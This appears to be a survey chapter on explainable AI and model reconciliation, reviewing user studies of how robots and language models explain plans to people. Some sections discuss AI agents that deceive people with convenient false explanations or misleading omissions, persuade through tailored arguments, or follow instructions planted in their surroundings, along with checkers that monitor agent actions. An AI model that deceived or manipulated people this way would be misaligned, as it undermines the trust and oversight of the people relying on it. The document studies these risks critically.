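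It also isn't known how long the benefit of predicted foils lasts. Buçinca and colleagues tested people in the same session, so *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes the result as an improvement in immediate independent performance. People may have remembered a few facts about seven exercises for ten minutes, or learned a better way to weigh competing goals. A test some weeks later, with exercises they hadn't seen, would help show which happened.

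### Predicting what an explanation will do

The exercise system predicts what people would choose without help, then assumes that a contrast with that choice will teach them something. Bayesian teaching instead predicts what a learner will conclude after each possible explanation. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) divides the method into four parts: the conclusion the learner should reach, the possible explanations, a model of the learner and a model of the teacher. The teacher selects explanations according to this rule:

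chance of selecting an explanation ∝ chance that it leads the learner to the right conclusion × prior chance of selecting it.

Suppose three sets of pictures would lead the learner to the right conclusion with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the teacher has no prior preference among them, it selects them with probabilities of 60%, 33% and 7%.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used the method to help people predict how an image classifier would label photographs. In one case the classifier mistook a barn for a flagpole, so the correct prediction was "flagpole". Participants saw two example pictures of barns and two of flagpoles, along with saliency maps showing that the barn's weather vane had influenced the classifier more than the building had. The researchers derived the maps from the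 same theory by treating each pixel as an example.

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would see what they saw, much as the participants in He and colleagues' study expected GPT-4o to share their economic preferences. Explanations made them more suspicious:

| What participants had to predict | No explanation | Examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's correct labels | 85.3% | 78.9% |
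| The classifier's errors | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All labels in the test | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The overall gain depends on the test containing twice as many errors as correct labels. At these rates, explanations would improve people's predictions only for a classifier that was wrong more than about 36% of the time. With a more accurate classifier, the extra suspicion would make people's predictions worse overall.

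The choice of examples did matter, whereas the comparison of predicted and random foils had not shown that the choice of foil did. Examples that the method rated as helpful improved predictions more than random ones did, but only when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, the choice of examples made no significant difference, and the saliency maps accounted for the improvement. This is possibly because the learner model was nearly the same network as the classifier, with a different final layer, so it may have been a poor guide to how people would respond to pictures that they would label differently from the classifier.

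Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, built their model of the learner from real decisions instead. Visitors to a research website judged whether short texts were written by a person or an AI, using an explanation that listed features to look for. Their 21,263 decisions were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers trained a program to predict these decisions from the text and the explanation, then trained a language model, Qwen 3.6, to write explanations that the program predicted would lead people to the right answer.

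In a new experiment, people who received these explanations were right 63.8% of the time, more than 8 percentage points better than with any other method tested, including a version that learned from a language model's guesses about what people would decide. Real data on people's decisions therefore helped, even though the prediction program, given two explanations of the same text, picked the one that had helped people more only 64% of the time. The experiment measured decisions people made with the explanation in front of them, so it doesn't show whether they got better at the task themselves.

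A system that can predict how people will respond can also make bad advice more persuasive. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that adapted its arguments to people's circumstances increased the share who reconsidered their decision from 35.0% to 59.2%. The recommendation and evidence were the same with and without tailoring, and people did not rate the AI's answers as any better. Buçinca and colleagues recommend giving contrastive explanations only when the AI is highly confident in its recommendation. This helps only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

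## Testing whether people understand

An explanation can change what someone decides without helping them understand the agent. A test of model reconciliation therefore has to measure three things:

- whether people ask for an explanation when a false belief is misleading them, and not when they already understand;
- whether they judge the behaviour correctly afterwards, which includes spotting real mistakes;
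- whether they can predict what the agent will do next time.

Someone can do well on one of these and badly on another. After hearing that the Fetch robot can't move until it has tucked its arm, an operator may correctly accept that the tuck was necessary. The same operator may then expect the robot to tuck its arm before picking up a block right beside it, which it doesn't need to do.

### Why satisfaction ratings are not enough

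Asking people whether an explanation satisfied them is easier than testing whether they understood it, but their answers are a poor guide to understanding. Satisfaction still matters if people will stop using a system that annoys them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared actionable explanations, which contain information people can use, with placebic ones, which sound like explanations but contain nothing useful. For example, "The robot took this route because it was the appropriate route" would be placebic. People's satisfaction with the two kinds did not differ significantly, but those who received actionable explanations scored significantly higher on a puzzle. The two kinds may still have differed in how satisfying they were, but researchers who used only a satisfaction survey could have missed the difference that the puzzle revealed.

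*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found only a weak correlation between people's satisfaction and their test scores when an agent explained a Social Security problem to people who knew little about the subject. The researchers think their result applies most strongly to agents that teach. This is plausible because beginners have trouble noticing when an explanation has left out something they needed.

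Some studies now measure understanding separately from satisfaction. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) set out to test whether 70 people could recognise why an agent had failed, and recorded their satisfaction, trust and mental effort as separate outcomes.

### What people write when they have to explain

Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies of model reconciliation based on the rescue scenario. In the first, participants took the robot's place. Each saw the true map with a route marked on it, beside a teammate's outdated map. They had to mark changes on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the route was possible and the best one. Each participant explained 12 routes. Twelve people could include as much information as they liked, and another ten had to include as little as possible.

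The unrestricted group mostly listed every difference between the maps, while the restricted group mostly gave minimally complete explanations. The researchers had expected both groups to leave out irrelevant details. They suggest that the unrestricted group didn't bother because the lists were short and there was no time limit. People can find a minimal explanation when someone tells them to, but this study gives no reason to think they do so by habit.

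The study does not show that people naturally explain by stating differences, because the researchers showed everyone how to mark changes on a map and told them to explain that way. They did this to compare different selections of changes, and they let participants add comments. Most participants agreed that the map changes were necessary, but they were less confident that the changes were sufficient. The paper's summary overstates this result by saying that participants largely agreed on both.

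The comments suggest what the map changes lacked. Some participants compared the cost of the route with the costs of alternatives, which would help a teammate who had the right map but couldn't easily work out which route was shortest. Others addressed particular routes the teammate might have expected. A few left out changes the teammate could infer from watching. For example, a teammate who has seen a robot drive through a corridor doesn't need to be told that it's clear.

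### Judging the robot's routes

The second study was the map game, in which 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps, knowing that the robot's map might be different, and had to decide whether the robot's route was the best one or merely one that worked. The scoring was as follows:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Judge the route correctly | +50 |
| Judge it incorrectly | −20 |
| Ask for an explanation | −5 |
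| Skip the map | 0 |
| Accept an impossible route | −400 |

None of the routes was impossible. The researchers included the last penalty to discourage guessing. Players received $10 plus a bonus of up to $10, depending on their score.

On six maps, the robot always took its own best route. On the other six, it sometimes took the route that was best on the player's map, or a compromise. Players who asked about one of the robot's best routes were randomly given a minimally complete explanation, every difference, or a version of the plan patch. The plan patch version showed that the route was possible and compared it with one the player might have expected, so it didn't always show that the route was the best.

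Chakraborti and colleagues report that players who asked were "overwhelmingly" able to choose correctly. Most players also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

The test of judgement was easier than it sounds, because the robot's route was always the best one when it gave a minimally complete explanation or the full list. A player who took any explanation as proof would have been wrong only on the maps where the plan patch was incomplete. The paper is inconsistent about how many of these there were, giving four when it describes the design but listing five by number in the results. Players did well on those maps too, which is the best evidence that they followed the explanations.

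The analysis also leaves out all players who didn't ask. Sreedharan and colleagues say these players may have had a different map in mind from the one on the screen, in which case the explanation wouldn't have suited them. That is a fair reason if the aim is to test the theory under its own assumptions. But a real robot also has to deal with these people, and the study doesn't show how well they judged the routes.

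Sarwar cites the map studies as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans. The studies suggest that it can be effective for people who ask. The evidence that it is natural is much weaker, because it comes from participants whom the researchers had told to mark changes on maps. The samples were also small, and the participants were young. The explainers were students aged 18 to 29, and the players were 19 to 31.

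### Why people ask too much or too little

About a third of the time, players asked about a route that was already the best on their own map. The researchers blame their own scoring for this, and the arithmetic supports them. A player who is right with probability p can expect

50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20

points without an explanation, and 45 points with one that settles the matter. Asking is therefore worthwhile for anyone less than about 93% sure. A player who asked on all 12 maps and judged every route correctly would have scored 540, exactly enough for the top bonus.

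These players had another good reason to ask. They knew their map might be out of date, so the route that looked best to them might not have been the shortest. The theory accounts for whether a plan looks best in the person's model, but not for how much the person trusts that model.

The opposite failure is more serious. About 40% of the time, players didn't ask about a route that was not the best on their map. The researchers' main explanation is that players missed the better route, but some may have seen it, marked the robot's as second best and saved the five points. Those players would have noticed the mismatch but wrongly assumed that their own map was right.

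Both percentages are approximate, and the one for unnecessary requests comes from only 40 cases. Chakraborti and colleagues' 2018 report of the study counts 447 cases in all, although 27 people judging 12 maps each could have produced only 324.

People's stated wishes for explanations don't predict when they will ask for one. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. They didn't know that the cup was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head. In every version, viewers said the robot should explain itself, even when its movements gave the most information about the cause. But viewers gave up nothing by agreeing that a robot should explain, whereas people who ask for an explanation lose points in a game or time in a rescue.

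Surprise and requests for explanation need to be measured separately. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) described six unexpected actions by a household robot, asked people to rate their surprise from 1 to 5, and then asked whether they wanted an explanation. Asking both questions in the map game would help distinguish players who noticed nothing odd from those who noticed something but didn't ask about it.

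More recent work still tends to leave out people who don't use explanations. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) assigned 131 people to explanations of plans from either a language model or fixed templates. It paid them up to £5 extra based on the quality of their best plan, which is a good practical measure. But it kept only participants who had used the explanation tool at least once.

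### Wording, pictures and kinds of correction

People can prefer one explanation to another of the same length. Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, found that people preferred corrections about the effects of actions to other kinds, such as those about the starting situation or the goal. A designer could include this preference in the difficulty scores used to search for minimal explanations. However, a preference is not evidence of understanding, so the designer should first check that people also learn more from these corrections.

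In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) measured understanding directly. Participants had to send a package between two cities by truck and plane. The researchers first taught them a model with one deliberate mistake, either the wrong starting place for the package or a missing rule that planes can fly only between hubs. Participants used this model to make a plan, then received a correction, answered seven questions about it and tried to fix their plan.

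This design avoids the main difficulty in testing model reconciliation, because the researchers knew what participants believed. They also checked whether participants could make a plan that worked in the mistaken model, and excluded the 30 of 200 who couldn't. In their study of the offline household robot, Vasileiou and colleagues had assumed that participants believed the introduction.

One group received the correction as text. The other also saw a diagram of the cities and a chart of what each action required, with the errors in colour. The results were:

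| Measure | With pictures (86 people) | Text only (83 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
| Average time, if they fixed it | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | 0.48 |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.02 |

Only the difference in comprehension was significant, and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for testing three measures. Pictures may well help, but this study doesn't show that they help people act on an explanation.

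Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but still failed to fix their plans. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to slips in entering the plan. Some may instead have understood the correction but been unable to work out what followed from it, which a comprehension quiz would not detect.

### The order of an explanation

*Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people revise their expectations after each statement in an explanation, and that large revisions take more effort. In the paper's example, Amy suggests going to the shops. Monica says that her car is ready and that the rain will stop soon, and only then mentions that the shops are closed for a holiday.

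The order of the three corrections about the Fetch robot matters for the same reason. If an operator hears about the tucked arm first, then the effect of tucking, then the lowered torso, they have to revise the expected plan only once. If they hear about the lowered torso first, then the arm, then the effect of tucking, they will add a separate crouch to the plan, then add a tuck, then remove the crouch.

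To learn which orders people prefer, the researchers asked participants to guide someone out of a damaged building by reporting one hazard at a time. A program then learned to score each possible order by adding up the estimated effort of its steps, based on features such as how many actions in the best plan each new fact would change. On new scenarios, it chose the same order as people in 23 of 27 cases. In a second task, an escape from a damaged nuclear plant, changes to the plan's actions again mattered a great deal, but changes to its cost hardly did.

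New participants then had to find their own way out of the plant after hearing the hazards in one of three orders:

| Order | Found the correct plan | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 | 58.4 |

The reduction in workload, which participants rated on a standard NASA questionnaire, was significant. The difference in success is less convincing, because one failure in 27 against seven in 48 could easily be chance, and only 12 people remained in the last group. The researchers also excluded anyone who took more than four minutes, which may have removed the people who found an order most confusing.

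### Explaining as the plan unfolds

An agent can also spread its explanation over the course of the task. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, imagine a voice assistant that mentions the lack of coffee beans when its user is about to make coffee, and the need for a packed lunch during breakfast. The difficulty is that a later statement can make an earlier action look wrong again. They tried three ways of choosing what to say before each action:

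- Make the whole plan so far match what the person expects, and check that later statements won't undo this.
- Make only the next action match, on the assumption that a busy person won't look back.
- Accept any equally good plan that begins in the same way as the agent's, which usually takes fewer statements.

The researchers tested these methods with a simulated Mars rover. They didn't tell participants that the rover's storage and memory were limited or that it had to calibrate its camera. While solving spatial puzzles, participants watched 30 actions, two of which the researchers had inserted at random, and marked any that seemed questionable. For comparison, one group received a minimally complete explanation at the start, and another received the same explanation in randomly timed pieces.

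| When the rover explained | Actions judged correctly | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| In pieces, at random times | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| To match the plan so far | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| To match the next action | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| To match any equally good plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

The planned methods did significantly better than either comparison, and participants found them less demanding. Random timing did worse than giving the whole explanation at once, so breaking up an explanation isn't helpful in itself. Zakershahrak and colleagues suggest that the average size of the pieces mattered most, but the randomly timed pieces contained just one statement each and had the worst results. It seems to matter more that people hear a fact when it is relevant to what they are watching.

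The study measured unnecessary doubts better than it measured misplaced trust. The researchers recruited 150 people but kept only the 94 who had identified the two random actions, so they couldn't tell whether any way of explaining made people overlook real faults. The task also didn't include the harm that delay can do. A commander who has to send a team through a corridor needs to know that it is blocked before the robot gets there.

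### Predicting what a language model will do

When the agent is a language model, researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict its answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A user would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, its explanation has misled the user about the model, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

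Some of these predictions would be correct without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor answer twice, with the same information each time except for the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns the improvement into a score, the normalised simulatability gain:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

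If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25% of the possible improvement. A negative score means the explanation made predictions worse.

The paper tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two details. Five other language models made the predictions. Explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap, but 5% to 15% of them misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

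People may benefit much less than these figures suggest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations improved the accuracy of two language models acting as judges by about 30 and 15 percentage points on average. The 28 human participants improved by only two points, a normalised gain of about 5%. A language model is also a poor substitute for human participants because, on the questions people had answered, a judge's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random yes-or-no guesses.

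The participants' comments help show why they gained so little. Explanations worked when they stated a rule that also answered the new question, and failed when that question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. One participant predicted the model would call police work dangerous just because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

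*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found less encouraging results, even with other models making the predictions. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong. The study looked at mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended requests, not decisions about similar records, so it is closer to the situations that model reconciliation is for.

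### A test to run

The following test uses the Fetch robot, but it would suit any agent whose rules the tester knows.

1. Give participants a short manual that omits all three facts about tucking and crouching. Ask them to write a plan for carrying a block across a room. Anyone who includes a tuck doesn't have the intended false belief, so analyse their results separately.
2. Show 12 of the robot's plans in random order. In four, it picks up a block without moving and does nothing surprising. In four, it tucks its arm and then moves. In the last four, it tucks its arm twice, which is a real fault.
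3. For each plan, ask participants how surprised they are and whether the robot could have left out a step. Let them request an explanation, to follow later, for a small charge.
4. Divide participants at random into three groups. Tell one that the robot "chose the plan that met its requirements". Tell another that it can't move until it has tucked its arm. Give the third all three missing facts. Do this whether or not they asked, so that the results don't depend on who was curious.
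5. Have everyone judge the 12 plans again.
6. Describe 20 new tasks and ask whether the robot will tuck its arm. It should do so in ten of them. In the others it stays where it is or has already tucked its arm. Repeat this step a week later with new tasks.
7. Ask for satisfaction ratings last, so that they don't influence the other answers.

Scoring starts with the requests. In eight of the plans, a step looks pointless to someone who believes the manual. One participant might ask about five of these (63%) and one of the four ordinary plans (25%). If the participant gave low surprise ratings to two of the three remaining plans with an odd step, they probably missed the step in those two. A high rating for the third suggests that they noticed the step but didn't think asking was worth the charge.

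Then compare the groups. These figures are invented:

| Measure | Empty explanation | One fact | All three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the necessary tuck | 25% | 85% | 85% |
| Spotted the unnecessary second tuck | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Predicted correctly, tuck needed | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Predicted correctly, no tuck needed | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Predicted correctly overall | 60% | 75% | 82.5% |
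| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The normalised gain in prediction over the empty explanation is (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 38%, for one fact and 56% for all three. Some problems appear only in the separate rows. Some people who heard one fact came to expect the robot to tuck its arm when it isn't going anywhere, and people who heard all three became more willing to excuse a real fault. A designer would have to decide which mistake was worse without help from the satisfaction ratings.

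The analysis should compare the groups using one score per person, because 20 answers from one person are not 20 independent results. The test needs far more people than the map game had. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, each group needs about 64 people. For a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, which Buçinca and colleagues found between predicted foils and one-sided explanations, each group needs about 130.

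The tester may not know the rule behind a language model's behaviour and will have to run the model to see what it does. Each new case needs several runs because the answer can vary. Participants can then estimate how often the model will give a particular answer. If the model edits a protected file in two runs out of ten, someone who predicts 20% has understood it better than someone who is certain it never will.

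## Checking what the explanation leaves out

A tester who knows the Fetch robot's rules can check whether people have learned the right ones. In ordinary use, nobody checks this. An agent that states only the relevant mismatches leaves out most of its model, which usually saves time and does no harm. But some omissions are dangerous, and the person may not be able to detect them from the explanation.

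### Errors that both sides share

Suppose the collapse has weakened the corridor floor, but the rescue robot and its commander both believe it will bear the robot's weight because both rely on the original blueprint. Since their models agree on this point, the robot's explanation of its route can state every difference between them without mentioning the floor, and the robot could still fall through it.

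Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, allow for such errors by adding a true model of the task, which neither the agent nor the person knows. If A, P and T are the sets of features in the agent's model, the person's model and the true model, the two sides can share an error in two ways:

- A feature is in both A and P but not in T, so both believe something false.
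- A feature is in T but in neither A nor P, so both have missed something true.

Neither kind appears in A Δ P, so even the full model difference would omit the weak floor.

The commander might instead have heard that the floor is weak and know that the robot hasn't. The commander would then correctly predict the robot's route, so the robot would have nothing to explain, but the commander would need to warn it.

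Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a program that helps a commander plan the response to several fires. In one example, RADAR's plan includes alerting the fire chief before sending out large engines or rescuers. The commander thinks this is unnecessary and asks for an explanation. RADAR lists the two rules that require the alert, and the commander accepts the one about rescuers but rejects the one about engines. RADAR then makes a new plan that respects this decision. When the commander asks it to explain the new plan, it has nothing to report, because no relevant mismatch remains between its model and the commander's. It would also have had nothing to report if the commander had been wrong about the engines, because an empty explanation means that the two models agree about the plan, not that they are right.

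An error that the agent and the person share usually shows only when something surprises them both at once. To find it sooner, the agent can list the assumptions its plan depends on and say where each came from. The commander can then see that the only evidence that the floor is sound is an old blueprint, and have someone inspect the floor. Chakraborti and colleagues suggested in 2017 that when nobody knows the true model, the agent might consider several possible models and narrow them down through dialogue. This would help only if at least one of those models included a weak floor.

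### Expected behaviour for unexpected reasons

Suppose a hospital robot brings a patient's tablets at eight every morning. The nurse expects this because the patient has to take them with breakfast, but the robot chose eight because the corridors are empty then. The delivery time surprises nobody, so the robot never explains it. The difference between the robot's reason and the nurse's shows only when breakfast is late and the tablets still arrive at eight.

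*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) lists correct behaviour "for the wrong internal reasons" as one way a robot's reasoning and actions can fail to match. With software agents, the reason can also matter for security. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) counts an action as aligned only if the agent acts to carry out the user's instruction, not one planted in its surroundings. An assistant that opens the right file because it followed an instruction on a web page has done no harm yet, but someone other than the user can direct its actions.

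The best check is to change the circumstance the supposed reason depends on. Kambhampati's *Explanations & Explainability* requires an explanation to be the real reason for a decision, so the decision should change if the explanation turns out to be false. The nurse could ask when the robot would bring the tablets if breakfast moved to nine. A planning program can answer by planning again with the new time. With a learned system, somebody would have to run the test.

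### True statements that hide what matters

Suppose the commander sends the robot to survey a distant room in case anyone is trapped there. Their models differ on three points:

- (a) The corridor is clear, but the commander thinks it is blocked.
- (b) Rubble blocks the route the commander expected.
- (c) Everyone has left the room.

As before, the robot needs to state only (a) to justify its route. Fact (c) doesn't affect the route, since the robot's goal is to survey the room whether or not anyone is in it. But (c) is what the commander most needs to know, because it would make them cancel the survey.

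The test of relevance is at fault. A mismatch counts as relevant only if it affects whether the plan is the best way to reach the goal, so a fact that would make the person give up the goal can count as irrelevant. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could call minimal explanations "lies by omission", because they may rely on a person's false beliefs to stay short.

Requiring the agent to be honest does not solve this. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods. A robot that states only (a) meets both definitions. The paper also describes asking a truthful system follow-up questions to check whether an earlier statement was misleading. The commander could ask, "Do you know of anything that makes this survey unnecessary?", but that only works if the commander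 thinks to ask. It would be safer to give the robot the reason for the survey along with the instruction, and have it report any mismatch that bears on that reason.

Medical law has a broader test of relevance. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) cites the 2004 case Chester v Afshar, in which a surgeon failed to warn a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient won without having to prove that she would have refused the operation if she had known the risk. By that standard, a person is entitled to hear a fact that bears on their decision, even if hearing it might not have changed what they decided.

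An omission of this kind often comes to light when the person says, "If I'd known that, I wouldn't have asked."

### When the mismatch is about goals

The robot and the commander differed about facts, and one sentence would have resolved the difference. If they knew all the same facts and still preferred different outcomes, their goals would differ, and the remedy would usually be to change the agent's goal. Model reconciliation can blur this distinction because it treats the goal as just another part of the agent's model. An agent can truthfully correct what a person believes about its goal and still keep pursuing the wrong one.

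In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) describe a user who asks a robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest leaves, poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard, but the user wanted good tea. The robot could explain that its goal was only to make tea. This would account for its choice, but the user would still have poor tea.

Asking "Are you sure that's all you want?" wouldn't help, because people leave out conditions they can't imagine the robot ignoring. Nobody specifies that tea should contain water. The paper's robot learns from a plan that the user suggests, which is to fetch a ladder, climb it and take down the good leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can still use the plan:

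1. It works out what would be true at the end of the plan according to the user's beliefs. The list includes good tea, but also a ladder beside the cupboard.
2. It assumes that everything the user wants is somewhere on this list.
3. It asks about particular items where necessary, then finds its own way to achieve the ones that matter.

People also leave things out of a request when they think those things will happen anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre. If the agent mentions the metro, the metro route may become the best one in the tourist's updated model, even though the tourist was looking forward to seeing the river. The paper's method identifies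 the places that the tourist would think every route must pass through, and looks for a route that includes them all. If there isn't one, the agent asks the tourist which places matter, choosing its questions to keep the expected number low.

The same problem arises when people specify a goal with a reward function, which assigns points to what an agent does. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) treats a reward function as a person's attempt to bring about certain outcomes. The function is misspecified if it would meet all the person's expectations in the person's own model, but the best behaviour in the agent's model could violate at least one. A reward function can therefore fail because of a mistake about facts, even when the person knows exactly what they want.

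In their example, a supervisor wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed up which switch leads there. The robot can't act after pressing a switch, so the reward has to favour one switch or the other. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor will send the robot to the unsafe state, so writing a better reward that the supervisor would also accept is impossible until they learn which switch is which.

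This result depends on attaching the points to the switches. Points for reaching the safe state would have worked in both models, so where possible, it is better to reward outcomes than steps. But the paper cites evidence that people often build a strategy as well as a goal into their rewards.

Mechergui and Sreedharan propose a method that uses the reward to infer what the person might expect of the agent. States that the best behaviour in the person's model never visits might be ones to avoid, and states that it always visits might be ones to reach. The agent looks for behaviour that meets all these expectations in its own model, and asks the person about any that conflict. In tests on grids of up to 144 squares, it needed an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the task. A simplified version of an earlier method, which asked no questions, violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations.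 The new method guarantees no violations, but the researchers gave it the person's exact model and correct answers to its questions.

Language models may not find hidden goals as reliably. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a user who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the user's current account, which leads to overdraft fees. The researchers gave language models an agent's model, a person's model and the plan the person expected, and asked them to identify the person's goals in standard planning problems. With the better of two prompts, the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found 44% to 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the domain, and identified the exact set of hidden goals in only 15% to 56% of problems.

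None of the models asked a question before answering, but the prompt told them to answer directly, so this is weak evidence that they wouldn't ask in a real conversation. When the researchers prompted the models to ask questions, with another language model playing the person, results improved greatly in some domains.

A goal mismatch is clearest when someone accepts every fact in an explanation and still objects. The agent should then ask about specific outcomes, preferably before it acts. Checking the result is also important. *SPEAR* (2026) points out that a user who reads "Your flight is confirmed" learns that the agent has booked a flight, but not whether the flight meets the user's requirements. Sometimes changing the surroundings is simpler, an approach that *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) develops. For example, a robot can't choose the wrong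 tea leaves if the cupboard contains only good tea.

### False explanations

The search for a minimal explanation allows only corrections that match the agent's model. Chakraborti and colleagues warned in 2017 that without this rule, a planner could produce explanations "it knows are not true, and thus deceive the human". Sreedharan and colleagues note that a search that allowed false statements would have to consider many more possible changes, so true explanations may be easier to compute. That extra computation is a weak safeguard, because one false statement can sometimes replace several true ones.

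Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people about a case like this. Participants imagined searching a building after an earthquake. Several heaps of rubble force one searcher to take a winding route, and a teammate asks why. A true explanation has to mention every heap, but falsely reporting that a certain door is blocked would be enough to explain the route. Some participants judged what they might tell a human or robot teammate, while others judged a robot's behaviour towards a human.

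People were fairly receptive to this white lie, and about 60% approved when the listener was a robot. When they learned that the teammate would probably find out, approval disappeared unless the teammate was a robot. They were more divided about influencing where a teammate searched by falsely reporting that an area was clear. Across all the scenarios, opinions split into two groups, and it made little difference whether a person or a robot misled the human teammate.

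Sreedharan and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that ordinary people seem open to deception when it is guaranteed to help the team. That summary omits the split in opinion and the effect of being found out. The questions also stated that the false information would improve the team's performance or explain the plan more effectively, but a real agent could not be sure of either. For example, the teammate might later need to escape through the door that the robot said was blocked. If the robot's information is wrong, its lie may not even help with the immediate task. Sreedharan and colleagues add that people may judge a robot more harshly for lying than for making an honest mistake.

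Participants were much happier with an explanation that was true but that the searcher hadn't used when planning. The explanation was that two parts of the building weren't connected on the upper side. Only 15% objected to it when both teammates were human. Such an explanation is reasonable if it passes Kambhampati's test, meaning that the searcher would have taken a different route if the two parts had been connected.

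*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* proposes that the ethics of lying in a negotiation depend on whether the situation includes an "invitation of trust", which varies between cultures. An agent that explains itself to a teammate is surely inviting trust, so this standard seems to rule out even convenient white lies.

A person may discover that an explanation is false when it conflicts with something they can check, or with what the agent does next, such as driving through the door it said was blocked. It is better to check each statement against the agent's model before the person hears it, and to keep a record for others to inspect. Kambhampati also warns against training a system to give whatever explanations seem to make people happy.

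### How far the remedies go

Monotonic explanations solve a narrower problem, because they only stop later corrections from making the plan look wrong. In the survey example, (a) alone is a monotonic explanation, because neither (b) nor (c) would make another route look better. The robot could therefore give one without mentioning that the room is empty.

Asking for the full difference would reveal (c) if the robot's estimate of the commander's model is right. If the robot wrongly assumes that the commander has heard about the evacuation, it will leave (c) off the list. The commander may also miss (c) if the list includes dozens of fallen walls, so the robot should start with differences that affect people's safety or the reason for the request. Even then, more information doesn't always make people more careful. In the writing-assistant study by Rismani and colleagues, participants who learned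 how the system worked tended to accept more of its flawed suggestions.

The robot could also let the commander inspect its estimate of their model. A line such as "You know that everyone has left the room" would expose the mistake. If the display includes the shared beliefs that the plan depends on, someone may also question the belief about the floor. People would also know that the system was modelling them. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people would be more guarded with social media platforms if they realised how actively the platforms profile them. But the commander would need time to read the display, and the robot might still choose what to include.

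A second party, either a person or a separate program, could compare the models without relying on the agent's choice of what to explain. It would need direct access to the agent's model, since a summary written by the agent could have the same gaps as its explanation. *When Actions Go Off-Task* describes a related but simpler check. Before an agent acts, a checker decides whether the proposed action is misaligned, based on the user's instruction, what has happened so far and what the agent can currently observe. An inefficient action can pass if it is a genuine attempt to help, whereas model reconciliation would treat the inefficiency as something to explain.

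This check doesn't require a model of everything the user believes, so it should be easier to build. But it may miss a goal that the user never stated, and approve the tea made with poor leaves. A second party that compares both models would be more likely to notice the problem if the user's model included the expectation of good tea.

Neither kind of checker will find an error that the robot and the commander share if it relies on the same blueprint they do. A checker needs independent evidence, such as an engineer's inspection of the floor. It should also examine a sample of actions that nobody has questioned, including the tablet deliveries that are on time every morning.
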